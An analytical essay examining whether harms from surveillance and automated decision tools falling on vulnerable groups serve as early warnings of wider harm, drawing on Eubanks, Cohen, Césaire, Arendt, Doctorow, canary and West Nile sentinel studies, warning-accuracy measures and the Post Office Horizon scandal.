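# Do AI harms to vulnerable groups serve as early warnings of broader harms?

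## The claim that harms to weaker groups foreshadow harms to everyone

In the early 2000s, a young mother on welfare in Troy, New York, told the political scientist Virginia Eubanks that her caseworker tracked her purchases through her electronic benefit card, which had replaced paper food stamps. Eubanks had not known that caseworkers could do this. The woman, whom Eubanks calls Dorothy Allen, warned her, "You're next," and told her to pay attention to what happens to women on welfare.

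Eubanks tells the story in the introduction to her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which the Milwaukee Independent reprinted. Allen's remark is a short form of the early-warning claim, which is that harm to a vulnerable group makes later harm to the wider population more likely and gives people enough warning to act. Lawyers, poets, political theorists and technology critics have made versions of it since the 1940s, about Native Americans, colonial subjects, prisoners and warehouse workers. The claim bears on artificial intelligence because, as Eubanks writes, the most sweeping automated decision tools are tested in "low rights environments", where few people expect officials to answer for what they do. If the claim is right, welfare offices and prisons are good places to look for AI harms that other people will face later.

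### Terms

A vulnerable group is one whose members are more exposed to a harm because they have less legal protection, money or political voice, or because the same system injures them more easily. Families on cash welfare in Maine are an example. In 2014 Governor Paul LePage's administration searched their benefit-card records and published online a list of 3,650 withdrawals from cash machines in smoke shops, liquor stores and other states. These were about 0.33 percent of the 1.1 million withdrawals in the period (Eubanks prints 0.03 percent, but that doesn't match her own figures), and the list showed where people withdrew cash but not what they bought. Legislators responded with a bill that would have required these families to keep every cash receipt for twelve months. In *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, an interview with Adler-Bell (2018), Eubanks suggested a quick test for such cases, which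 is to ask whether the designers could do this to anyone other than poor and working people.

Broader harm means harm that reaches people outside the group first affected, including people with ordinary legal protection and political influence. The US National Security Agency's mass collection of communications data, which Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013, covered such people. A technology that spreads only from prisoners to asylum seekers has not yet done broader harm in this sense.

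An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, as when a face-matching program leads police to arrest the wrong person. Outsiders often can't tell whether a harm was an AI incident. In October 2015, about a week after Eubanks and her partner changed health insurers, four men beat him badly. The new insurer refused more than $62,000 in claims for his surgery, and its staff blamed a missing start date in the database. Eubanks suspects that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged the family, but she never found out whether it had. The refusal may have been an AI incident if she is right, but not if a clerk just failed to enter the date.

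### The miner's canary

Coal miners took canaries underground because gas would overcome the birds before it harmed people. Felix Cohen, the lawyer behind the standard handbook of federal Indian law, compared American Indians to these canaries in *The Erosion of Indian Rights, 1950-1953* (Cohen, 1953), writing that the Indian "marks the shift from fresh air to poison gas in our political ...". He held that the treatment of Indians, more than that of other minorities, improves and worsens with the country's faith in democracy. He also likened their place in America to that of the Jews in Germany. Rennard Strickland, in *Indian Law and the Miner's Canary*, reads the passage as Cohen looking back on the Holocaust from an American setting.

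Indian Country Today's *Getting a bead on Felix Cohen's miner's canary* recounts that Cohen was attacking Dillon Myer, the commissioner in charge of the federal Indian Bureau, for undoing progress towards tribal self-government. Cohen calculated that between 1851 and 1951 congressional appropriations to the tribes fell by about 80 percent while those to the Bureau rose by about 53,000 percent. These figures don't show whether other Americans later lost liberties in the same way. Myer had run the wartime camps for Japanese Americans, and he brought former camp wardens with him to supervise tribes. This suggests that the methods spread from one minority to another, but not that they spread to Americans in general.

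Cohen's sentence describes a gauge more than a forecast, since a gauge shows the current state of the air and can register improvement as well as decline. *The Miner's Canary* (2002), by the law professors Lani Guinier and Gerald Torres, moved the image closer to prediction. They extended it from Native Americans to racial minorities generally, called their distress "the first sign of a danger that threatens us all", and warned other people that they ignored it at their own peril. Guinier and Torres wanted to change the air in the mine rather than fit the canary with a tiny gas mask. The change would come through a movement that people of color would lead and others would join. They called the project "political race", a term that covers both the diagnosis and the organising.

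The metaphor of the canary in the coal mine assumes that harms to weaker groups and harms to everyone else have the same cause. The canary and the miners breathe the same air, and the canary collapses first because it is more vulnerable to the gas. Its collapse does not make the air more dangerous for the miners. If the metaphor holds, harm to a weaker group is evidence of a danger to everyone, and protecting only that group, like giving the canary a gas mask, leaves everyone else at the same risk.

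### The imperial boomerang

Writers on empire describe a different route, in which harm to the weaker group helps cause the later harm. The imperial boomerang is the thesis that governments come to use at home the methods of control they developed in their colonies. Its best-known form is in *Discourse on Colonialism*, an essay that Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, published in 1950 and revised five years later. Césaire (1955) argued that Hitler had applied to Europe procedures that Europeans had until then kept for Algerians, Indians and Africans. He thought this happened through moral habit. Each time soldiers torture someone in Madagascar and people in France accept it, he wrote, a little more poison enters Europe. In his account, colonisers who get used to seeing other people as animals turn into animals themselves, and the respectable classes eventually wake to a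 "terrific reverse shock", with secret police and full prisons in their own cities.

Césaire's main purpose was to accuse. He wrote that the Europeans who were astonished by Nazism had tolerated it while it fell on other peoples, and that "before they were its victims, they were its accomplices". He was explaining a catastrophe that had already happened, although he also warned that capitalist Europe was heading towards another Hitler. His essay also quotes the opposite theory. Carl Siger, a French writer on colonisation, had argued in 1907 that colonies gave room for violent activities which would meet resistance at home, and so could act as "a safety valve for modern society". If Siger was right, violence abroad reduces violence at home, and harm to colonial subjects is a sign that Europeans are safer. Césaire quoted him with deserved disgust, but that does not settle whether colonial violence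 made Europeans safer or put them in danger.

Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, developed her own account in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Temin's *Nothing much had happened* summarizes her "boomerang" as the process by which authoritarian practices from the colonies erode constitutional politics in the ruling country. Temin adds that the effect is missing from many settler colonies, because settlers who win independence no longer have a ruling country for the practices to return to. The United States, which Cohen wrote about, was such a colony, so Cohen's canary and Arendt's boomerang are not the same claim.

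In a preface she added in 1967, Arendt mentioned the boomerang while explaining why the European powers did not resort to massacre, which she wrote might have broken the nonviolent rebellion in India. They held back out of moral scruple and political apprehension, she wrote, partly because of the "much-feared boomerang effect upon the mother countries". In this case, people were restrained because they foresaw that colonial violence could return home. Arendt did not turn her causal history into a rule for prediction. She denied that imperialism must always end in totalitarianism and warned that however much we learn from the past, it will not "enable us to know the future".

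Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher, made the idea more general in a 1976 lecture. He said that colonisers had carried European models of rule to other continents, but also that "a whole series of colonial models was brought back to the West", a line quoted at the start of Verso's *The Imperial Boomerang*. As a result, he argued, Western states could practise something like colonisation on their own populations. Foucault's version is easier to check than Césaire's because it concerns institutions and techniques of power rather than conscience, and a historian can trace a police manual or a fingerprint file from one office to another.

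### Poor communities and the adoption curve

Eubanks published her version of the claim, *Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities*, in the *American Prospect* at the start of 2014, six months after the first Snowden disclosures. She wrote that the disclosures astonished many Americans but not her, because of what Allen had told her a decade earlier. Poor and working-class Americans, she wrote, "already live in the surveillance future". Her argument is that a caseworker reading purchase records and an intelligence agency reading phone records put people in a similar position. This is weaker than showing that one led to the other, and the NSA did not need the example of food stamps to start collecting data. The title refers to prediction, but none of the four lessons that Privacy International's *What to learn from the experience of surveillance of marginalised groups*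 attributes to Eubanks is a prediction. They are that surveillance is a civil rights issue, that technologies carry their designers' biases, that people are resisting, and that the debate should move away from privacy rights.

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks did predict that systems "first designed for the poor will eventually be used on everyone". She also judged that Allen's warning had already come true across the class spectrum. Her prediction is stronger than the early-warning claim needs because it covers everyone, and it sets no date by which a critic could call it wrong.

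Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, states the forecast most explicitly and calls it the "shitty technology adoption curve". In a March 2025 Pluralistic blog post, *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers*, he wrote that people can predict how abusive technologies will be used on them by watching how they are used on people with less social power. He argues that rich people get results when they complain, so a company or agency with an abusive tool starts with prisoners, refugees and mental patients. Using it on them smooths out the faults and makes the practice seem normal. The tool then spreads to immigrants, blue-collar workers and schoolchildren, and eventually to the rich and powerful. His usual example, given in *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model* (2023), is a camera over the dinner table, which twenty years earlier meant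 that the diner was probably in a maximum-security prison and now means that he has bought a home automation system.

In the Amazon post, Doctorow applies the curve to a single company. Amazon tracks its warehouse workers' pace and penalises them for "time off task", and he expects its programmers to face similar treatment. He thinks programmers have been treated well because they were hard to replace, and that they are losing this protection after technology companies cut about 260,000 jobs in 2023 and 150,000 in 2024. On this account, harm reaches the next group when that group loses its bargaining power, which is easier to test than the idea that harm spreads by itself. He writes that the only way to defeat the curve is for technology workers and gig workers to stand together.

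### What the different versions commit their authors to

These writers are variously forecasting, explaining causes, accusing bystanders and calling for solidarity, often two or three of these at once. People often quote them as if they agreed because they all describe harm reaching the weak early. But evidence against a forecast may not count against an accusation. Césaire's accusation would stand even if his boomerang claim were completely wrong as history, because a French citizen who was indifferent to torture in Madagascar did wrong whether or not anyone later tortured people in Paris.

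Explaining how past harms spread is also different from predicting whether new ones will. Foucault may be right that a series of colonial models came back to the West, but a reader would still not know how many stayed in the colonies, which someone assessing a new technology needs to know. And in Arendt's Indian example, broader harm did not occur, partly because people feared it. A warning that people heed in this way looks like a mistake if it is judged only as a prediction.

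Calls for solidarity that warn "you're next" give listeners a selfish reason to care. Cohen gave a reason not to rely on self-interest alone in his 1949 essay on Indian self-government, where he first used the canary image. He ended the essay by saying that people who fight for civil liberties only for their own side "believe not in civil liberties but in our side". He wanted support from people who never expected to be in the Indians' position. Allies recruited by warnings of a shared danger may leave if they learn that it won't reach them. Organisers also gain from telling people they are next whether or not it is true, so the popularity of the message is poor evidence for its accuracy.

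### Four premises

Only the forecast can serve as an early-warning system, and it needs four things to be true:

1. Harms reach vulnerable groups before they reach other people.
2. The harms then spread to the wider population.
3. The early harm resembles the later one closely enough to inform people about it.
4. Someone can see the early harm and act on it before the broader harm arrives.

The historical and AI cases that follow test each of these four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. How reliable a sign must be before it is worth acting on is a separate question.

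Doctorow's point about complaints is a plausible reason to expect the order in premise 1, though Foucault remarks that colonisers exported European methods, so some tools of control started at home. The texts above assert the spread in premise 2 most confidently but give the least support for it. Eubanks writes that people of color, migrants and the poor carry a much higher burden of monitoring than advantaged groups do, and a burden can stay that uneven for a very long time without becoming general. In Myer's example of the wardens, the spread was to another vulnerable group rather than to the general population.

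The resemblance between early and later harms is easy to overstate, because a technology can spread without causing the same harm everywhere. Unlike a prisoner, the owner of a home camera system can switch it off. Amazon's warehouse workers are injured at three times the rate of those at competing firms, by Doctorow's figures. Software that counts a programmer's keystrokes might make her miserable, but it will not wear out her joints in the same way. Eubanks's trouble with her insurer shows the difference that money and standing make. Her employer's human resources staff got her cover reinstated within days and friends raised $15,000, though clearing up the refused claims still took a year. A family on public assistance that lost its cover through a similar flag would have had less to fall back on. Eubanks could have learned from that family's experience what kind of error to expect, but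 not how badly it would hurt her.

Allen knew about the card, but Eubanks, who was working on technology with poor women in the same town, did not. Eubanks says that policymakers of the time were actively ignoring what poor people could have told them. There was time to act, since roughly ten years passed between the remark and the Snowden disclosures. Publicity is not always enough either. In September 1883 *Le Figaro* printed an account of French troops firing on Vietnamese fugitives at Thuan-An and amusing themselves afterwards by counting the dead. Seventy years later, Césaire complained that the French had known of such things and accepted them.

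## What would make one group's harm a reliable warning for others

The canary in Cohen's image was also a real gas detector, and engineers timed how fast it reacted. The British physiologist John Scott Haldane promoted the use of small animals underground, beginning with mice. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical survey of the period, describes thirty men climbing down into the Snaefell mine on the Isle of Man who found it hard to breathe and turned to escape. Carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without colour or smell, killed nineteen of them. Later parties used Haldane's test, which works because mice react to the gas much sooner than men do.

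### How a canary warns a miner

Canaries reacted to carbon monoxide faster than mice when the US Bureau of Mines put both into air containing 0.25 percent of the gas. The Colliery Guardian (1913) reported that the canary showed distress after two minutes and collapsed after three, while the mouse showed distress after six and collapsed after twelve. Pigeons showed only slight distress after eleven minutes. The Colliery Guardian also reported that a man left similar air after twenty minutes with little discomfort, but became very sick an hour later and took eight hours to recover. He seems to have been on the Bureau's staff, since Burrell and Seibert (1916) mention in *Gases Found in Coal Mines* that the same dose had made one of them ill for eight hours.

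Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930) explained in *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* that canaries react sooner than people because they breathe much more air in proportion to their blood. Carbon monoxide poisons the bird and the miner in the same way, so a miner who sees the bird sway on its perch can infer that the gas will poison him next, without knowing anything else about the mine.

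Even so, Yant and colleagues warned that the margin of time was "not very wide", because the miner absorbs gas while the bird is sickening. The man in the Bureau's test still felt well enough at twenty minutes, but he had already absorbed too much gas to avoid becoming ill later. Some birds also tolerate more gas than others, and a canary may sit quietly and react more slowly in cold air, so a miner with a healthy-looking bird could still be in danger.

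According to Burrell and Seibert, a canary that collapsed always recovered if it reached good air quickly, and it could go on working. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some miners carried their birds in a special cage designed to revive them, something like the gas mask that Guinier and Torres joked about. People are much less suited to serve as warnings because they can take far longer to recover. The Bureau knew of men who had needed months to recover from slow poisoning.

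The birds were also useful against only one kind of danger. Coal dust damages the lungs over years, which a bird on a short trip underground can't reveal. Haldane, despite his major contributions to gas detection, declared in 1923 that coal dust was harmless and even protected miners against tuberculosis. According to *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles*, the harm became clear only when pathologists in Cardiff examined miners' lungs between 1930 and 1950. Other animals are also useful for detecting only some dangers. *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents* lists evidence that sheep and cattle could give early warning of an anthrax attack but dogs and pigs could not. Similarly, good evidence that welfare recipients' experience foreshadowed the tracking of purchases would not show that it foreshadows wrongful arrests.

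### Dead birds and West Nile virus

Public health officials apply the canary's principle in sentinel surveillance, watching a chosen group for signs of a disease that threatens a larger one. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* explains that the chosen group can give earlier warning if it is more susceptible to the disease or has more contact with it. In discussing deer and farm animals, *A survey of the transmission of infectious diseases/infections* points out that the two populations must also be linked, at least by location, and that the sentinels must respond demonstrably to the disease.

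New York City built such a system against West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry between birds and people. In 1999 the virus caused 59 severe cases of brain inflammation there, seven of them fatal. The city then asked residents to report dead birds by telephone or online. Mostashari, Kulldorff and colleagues (2003), in *Dead Bird Clusters as an Early Warning System for West Nile Virus*, used software to search each day for areas where the past week's reports were unusually high. They compared each area with its own earlier reports because some neighbourhoods always report more dead birds than others. They left out pigeons, which die often but seldom of this virus.

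The team first replayed the records for 2000. The method would have raised an alarm on 14 June, when part of Staten Island had 14 reports against an expected 5. The first person to fall ill that year, also on Staten Island, did so 36 days later, on 20 July. The results for 2001 are better evidence, because the system ran live from 22 June and forecasting a season is harder than replaying one whose outcome is known. Repeated clusters in eastern Queens prompted the city to begin clearing mosquito larvae and standing water on 27 June, about three weeks before a laboratory confirmed the virus there. By the team's count, clusters that season came between 0 and 40 days before people fell ill, with a median of 12, although the team's table of dates puts one cluster, in eastern Brooklyn, two days after the patient's illness began. People catch the virus some days before they feel ill, so there was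 less time to prevent infections than these figures suggest.

Clusters of dead birds can also mislead. Poison can kill birds in one place, and local news coverage can produce a burst of reports even when no more birds than usual have died. Even infected birds do not always precede human illness. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* records that in 1999 investigators found infected birds in 2 counties in Connecticut and 16 in New Jersey, but neither state reported a human case.

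Eidson, Kramer and colleagues reported in *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus* (2001) that infected birds gave the first confirmation of the virus in 60 of New York State's 62 counties, and that they were found more than three months before the first human cases. The lead time was long, but a sign that appears in almost every county does little to help officials decide which ones to spray. For that, they needed a comparison between counties with and without early bird infections, which Guptill, Julian and colleagues made in *Early-Season Avian Deaths from West Nile Virus as Warnings of Human Infection* (2003). Using data from 2001 and 2002, they found that counties reporting infected birds early in the season were more likely than other counties to report human cases later. Most accounts that present one group's harm as a warning to others have no comparison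 group in which the early harm was absent.

Unlike the miner's canary, New York's birds help to cause the human outbreak, because the virus multiplies in them and mosquitoes then carry it to people. That makes them closer to Césaire's imperial boomerang. Either kind of link can support a warning, so the early-warning claim can hold whether Césaire or Cohen better described how harm spreads.

### Why harm may reach one group first

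A harm may reach a group first because the group's members are more easily injured, are exposed to it sooner, or have less power to refuse it. The word "vulnerable" covers all three cases, but they give other people different reasons to worry, and sometimes no reason.

Harm to one group can warn others when everyone faces the same danger but that group is more susceptible to it, like a canary in a coal mine. If a chatbot gives all its users the same bad advice about painkillers, users with weak kidneys may be the first to end up in hospital, and everyone else has cause for concern. The inference holds only if a higher dose would harm other people too. A peanut can kill someone with an allergy, but that is no warning to people without the allergy.

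A group can be exposed to a harm earlier than others without being more frail. In the autumn of 2009, Christakis and Fowler tracked flu among 744 Harvard students (*Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, 2010). They chose 319 students at random, and those students named the other 425 as friends. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the named friends tend to know more people than average, and an infection passing from person to person should reach them sooner. By the university clinic's diagnoses, the outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends, although the gap between the two groups later closed. The friends caught flu earlier because of their position in the network, and the infection went on to reach the others through ordinary contact.

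These student sentinels were useful because they were unusually well connected. Prisoners and asylum seekers are often cut off from other people, and a technology first used in a prison has no obvious way to spread beyond it. It may spread through a supplier with other customers or through a change in the law, but anyone who treats harm to prisoners as an early warning has to show that such a route exists.

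A group's lack of power can explain why it is harmed without making that harm a warning for others. *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles* notes that legislators took no interest in the working conditions of the poor, including miners, until the early nineteenth century, and that workers got little protection for another hundred years. Dust was ruining miners' lungs, but legislators did not work at the coal face, so they had little reason to fear the same disease. The miners' lack of power explains why they were harmed and why the harm continued. Their harm would have been a warning for other people only if those people had been about to lose their own power to refuse, as Doctorow thinks Amazon's programmers are.

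A harm aimed at a group because of who its members are may never spread beyond it. Software that picks out speakers of a minority language for questioning doesn't threaten people who speak only the majority language, however accurate it becomes. The agency that runs it could later use similar software against trade unionists or journalists, but that would take a new decision, and the harm to the first group would not show whether anyone was about to make it. Such a harm is weak evidence about what will happen to everyone else, though it may deserve more urgent action than one that is about to spread.

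Real groups often fit more than one of these descriptions. Dorothy Allen could not easily refuse her benefit card, and a mistaken cut in her benefits would also have hurt her more than a mistaken bank charge hurts someone with savings. To judge whether her experience was a warning for others, Eubanks would have needed to know which of these facts mattered most. If it was Allen's inability to refuse, people who could still refuse were in a different position.

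### The technology, the harm and the habit

People who say that something "spread" may mean a technology, the harm it did, or an institution's habit of using it. These can spread separately. Suppose a welfare office buys a program to score claimants for fraud and stops paying anyone with a high score until they prove their innocence. If a bank buys the same program for mortgage applications, the technology has spread. But if the bank only asks high-scoring applicants for one more payslip, the harm has not spread, because they lose an afternoon rather than their food money.

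The harm can also spread to other groups without the original technology. The tax office might write different software that wrongly freezes ordinary taxpayers' accounts, leaving them short of money as the claimants were. Or a manager who moves from the welfare office to the pensions department might bring the rule of stopping payments before investigating, with no software at all. Myer's former camp wardens are a real example, since they brought experience rather than any device.

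Technologies are the easiest of these to trace because they leave patents, contracts and invoices. Histories that follow a device from a colony or prison into general use can therefore make the spread of harm look more complete than it was. Habits are harder to trace because they leave fewer such records, and a history of devices may miss them altogether. Because the early-warning claim is about harm, a technology or habit that spreads without doing harm in its new setting doesn't yet confirm the claim, though it may be a reason to keep watching there.

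### Measuring a warning

Four measures describe how good a warning sign is. Sensitivity is the share of events that the sign preceded. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings after which the event occurred. The likelihood ratio compares how often the sign appears before the event with how often it appears when no event follows, and a ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. Lead time is the time between the first visible harm and the broader one.

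The first three can differ widely from the impression that stories leave, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 harmful technologies start with a vulnerable group, and 20 of those spread to the general population. The other 50 start with some other limited group, such as surgeons or rich hobbyists, and 30 of those spread. The sign is that a technology started with a vulnerable group. Now suppose instead that 35 of the first 50 spread, and 15 of the second 50.

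| | 20 and 30 become general | 35 and 15 become general |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20 of 50 = 40% | 35 of 50 = 70% |
| Sign present among technologies that stayed limited | 30 of 50 = 60% | 15 of 50 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 20 of 50 = 40% | 35 of 50 = 70% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 | 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 |

With the first set of numbers, a writer could fill a book with twenty true stories of technologies that began with the powerless and ended with everyone. Yet half of all the technologies became general, and only 40 percent of those that started with a vulnerable group did. Learning that a technology began in a prison should make a reader slightly less worried about meeting it. With the second set, the same news raises the chance from 50 to 70 percent, and the early-warning claim is right about the direction. (Sensitivity and predictive value match in each column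 only because 50 technologies carry the sign and 50 become general. Usually they differ.)

A high predictive value is not enough by itself. If 35 of the 50 technologies in each group became general, the predictive value would still be 70 percent, but the likelihood ratio would be 1, because harmful technologies would be equally likely to become general wherever they started.

Predictive value also depends on how common the event is, whereas likelihood ratios do not, as OpenAnesthesia's *Diagnostic Accuracy and Prediction* explains for medical tests. Multiplying the odds of the event before seeing the sign by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. With even starting odds and a ratio of 2.33, the chance of the event is 70 percent, as in the table. If only one harmful technology in ten ever became general, the starting odds would be 1 to 9, and the same ratio would raise the chance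 to only 21 percent. Matthews (2025) gives a more extreme example from breast cancer screening. A test that is right 90 percent of the time, for women with and without the disease, has a likelihood ratio of 9, but so few of the women tested have cancer that a positive result can still mean only a 4 percent chance of it.

Treating more things as warning signs makes a method more sensitive, but it also produces more false alarms. Ecologists face this problem when they try to predict the collapse of a lake or fishery. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) sets the share of real collapses that a method must catch at 90 percent, then estimates how many false alarms result. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention similarly weighs timeliness, sensitivity and predictive value together when it evaluates systems for detecting outbreaks, and it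 notes that investigating false alarms can be expensive. Someone who predicts that every abuse of prisoners will spread to the wider public may miss very little, but the public won't know which predictions to act on.

Lead time depends on what observers record as well as on how fast harm moves. Christakis and Fowler's lead time fell from 13.9 days to 3.2 when they used students' own reports of symptoms instead of clinic diagnoses. In New York, the median warning came 12 days before an illness began but 17 days before a doctor diagnosed it. The most important interval is between when someone able to act could have known about the early harm and when action stops helping. For the man in the Bureau of Mines test, action stopped helping well before he felt sick.

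An absence of reported harm in a vulnerable group can also be misleading. *Comparative Susceptibility to PM2.5-Induced Pulmonary Pathology*, which discusses pets as sentinels for fine-particle air pollution, describes a large study that found a signal in vet visits and a smaller one that found no significant correlation. It attributes the difference mainly to the number of animals and how much their exposure varied. Similarly, a few dozen people in one detention centre may be too few to reveal an AI fault that would injure one person in a thousand.

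### The cases that people remember

Stories about harms that spread are easier to find than stories about harms that did not, because people living with a harm look for its origins. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, examined how this kind of search affects the evidence. They took the fallacy's name from trials such as *People v. Collins*, in which a mathematics instructor put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. A small chance that an innocent person matches does not imply a small chance that a person who matches is innocent, since several people in a city of millions might match.

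To test the parallel in ecology, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population in unchanging conditions. In 266 runs, the population died out by chance alone. The standard warning signs, such as increasingly wide swings in population size, appeared more often in those runs than in the runs as a whole. Someone who tested the signs only on collapsed populations would have concluded that they detect a deteriorating environment, even though conditions in the simulation never deteriorated.

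A historian runs a similar risk by starting with a technology that is now widespread and searching its past for uses on prisoners or migrants. Cameras, databases and identity numbers have had so many early uses that at least one probably involved a vulnerable group. At best, the search measures sensitivity, which is how often a general harm began with a vulnerable group. It can't measure predictive value, because it leaves out the technologies that never spread beyond such a group, like the 30 in the invented example with 20 successes.

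The remedy is to start from the early warnings and see which prove right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this with 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, a positive predictive value of 58 percent. Mazur also found that unusual efforts to increase news coverage of a warning were unrelated to whether it was right. His cases were warnings famous enough to make the list, and they did not concern vulnerable groups in particular. The 58 percent therefore does not estimate how often harm to a vulnerable group warns of broader harm, but his method is worth copying.

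How reliable warnings appear can depend as much on how researchers define a false alarm as on how they choose their cases. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of "late lessons" included only true warnings that nobody had acted on. In its successor, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and accepted only four as such, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the regulation of saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored.

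The count of false positives does not show that most warnings are true, because it included only cases with both government regulation and high scientific confidence that the suspected danger was absent. It excluded the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no regulator had acted on it. That rule makes sense for studying how often governments overreact, but a study of how often warnings come true would need to count the vaccine scare, which was a very damaging false alarm.

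### Five outcomes

To follow cases forward, a researcher needs names for the ways they can end, including the ones that make poor stories. Five labels cover them:

- General spread: the harm reaches the population at large, including people with ordinary legal protection and political influence.
- Partial spread: the harm reaches some people with ordinary protection but leaves most of them alone, or reaches them in a clearly milder form.
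- Sideways spread: the harm reaches other vulnerable groups and nobody else.
- No spread: the harm stays with the first group or ends there.
- Reverse direction: the harm starts in the general population and moves to a vulnerable group.

The labels describe how the harm spread rather than how the technology spread. In the invented example, a bank bought the fraud program but used it gently, so the welfare case does not count as general spread. General and partial spread both count as broader harm, though a supporter of the early-warning claim who counts both will get a higher predictive value than a critic who counts only general spread. Sideways spread harms another group but does not confirm a warning to the general public. In a reverse-direction case, the general population would have been the better place to look for the warning.

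Each label also needs a date, since a harm that has spread only to other vulnerable groups after ten years may reach the general population after thirty. Cases too recent to judge should stay unlabelled, just as Hansen and Tickner set aside the third of their cases that were unsettled. A "no spread" label should also include the reason the harm didn't spread. If clearing mosquito larvae had prevented every human infection in a New York neighbourhood, the records would have listed the dead birds there as a false alarm.

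## Why harmful technologies reach weaker groups first, and what carries them further

Harms to vulnerable groups can serve as early warnings only if they reach those groups before other people. When Virginia Eubanks began working with poor women in Troy, the women told her they had plenty of contact with computers. As she recalled in her interview with Adler-Bell, they were meeting new technology in the criminal justice system, the welfare office and low-wage jobs, where she had not been looking for it. At the time, many people who studied technology and inequality worried about a "digital divide", in which poor people would fall behind because they had too little contact with computers.

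Dorothy Allen's benefit card is her best-known example. Allen's account is good evidence that caseworkers read claimants' purchase records, but weaker evidence that welfare claimants were the first to have their purchases recorded. Supermarkets had been recording other shoppers' purchases through loyalty cards since the 1990s, and credit card companies had kept spending records for even longer. This recording was already fairly widespread, but it did not harm better-off shoppers in the same way, because no caseworker with a say over their income was reading their records.

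### Why some people are exposed early

Some people have fewer legal rights against being watched. American prisoners have no right to privacy in their cells, and customs officers can search a traveller's bags at the border without a warrant. In *Punitive Surveillance*, the law professor Kate Weisburd argues that courts also leave people outside prison unprotected by treating electronic monitoring as a "condition" of punishment or as mere regulation. She thinks this misunderstands the case law. Welfare offices can also attach conditions to their payments. Under the American welfare reform of 1996, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, mothers who did not name their children's fathers lost their basic support. Mothers living on their wages could keep the name private because the agency had no payments to withhold.

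People in these positions also can't opt out of a product they dislike, the way a shopper can decline a loyalty card. A claimant has to use the benefit card to draw her benefits. *Luxury Surveillance*, an essay by Chris Gilliard and David Golumbia in Real Life, points out that people leaving jail or awaiting an immigration hearing may have to wear a GPS tracker and pay for it. The manufacturer loses little business if they dislike the device, since the agency chooses it. Logic, a technology magazine, observes that the companies call these wearers their "clients" while giving them a worse product than a basic consumer fitness tracker.

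Officials also run less political risk when they test a tool on people with little influence. The Century Foundation writes that the blunter methods of surveillance, such as stop-and-frisk and compulsory questioning, are conspicuous in the lives of those "least empowered to object". Michigan Radio's *Technology & Opportunity* reports that authorities piloted closed-circuit cameras in poor communities before richer ones, whose residents had more means to protest. Researchers who talked to people in the poor communities found that the cameras made residents more anxious rather than safer. Doctorow's adoption curve depends mostly on who can complain effectively.

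Harmful technologies also reach weaker groups first because governments set aside money for controlling particular groups, and suppliers build what that money will buy. Jefferson (2022), in *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US*, traces much of American police equipment to such funds. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's War on Crime created the first national agency for modernising city police forces. When prisons later became overcrowded, authorities released people early with GPS bracelets. A firm with a new tracking device could therefore sell it to a probation department without having to persuade the public to wear it.

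Eubanks observes that marginalised people are "both on the cutting edge of surveillance, and stuck in its backwaters". The causes above explain why both can be true, since an agency with a captive population can impose a new tool on those people early or leave them with an old one.

### Harms that began with other people

All of these causes concern tools that an authority imposes. A company that earns money from customers or advertisers has reason to start with people who have money to spend.

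Web tracking and credit scoring both started with people whom companies wanted as customers, rather than with poor people. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced cookies in 1994 so that websites could recognise returning visitors, and advertising networks soon used these small files to follow people from site to site. Internet users in the 1990s were richer and better educated than the average American, which made them worth following. Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit scoring system to an American lender in 1958. Landlords and some employers also began checking credit records, so a missed payment could keep someone from getting a flat or a job. Poor people may have suffered most from this.

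The Horizon scandal is a harder case for premise 1, because it severely harmed respectable people. Horizon was an accounting system that the British Post Office introduced from 1999 and required sub-postmasters to use. Sub-postmasters ran local branches as independent businesses, often alongside a shop. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The Post Office's contracts held sub-postmasters responsible for losses, so it demanded repayment, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. The system that ruined these shopkeepers had grown out of a project to pay welfare benefits by swipe card, which the government abandoned in 1999.

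Like Allen, the sub-postmasters could not do their jobs without the system and had to pay for its errors. That does not make them a vulnerable group, because if being harmed by a system were enough to count as vulnerable, premise 1 would be true by definition and predict nothing. In 1999, sub-postmasters would not have been anywhere near the bottom of a ranking of British people by income, legal rights and political voice. But anyone who asked which people had to use the new software and could not dispute its figures would have identified them immediately. Being unable to refuse a system or dispute its output seems to be a better guide than poverty to where this sort of harm starts.

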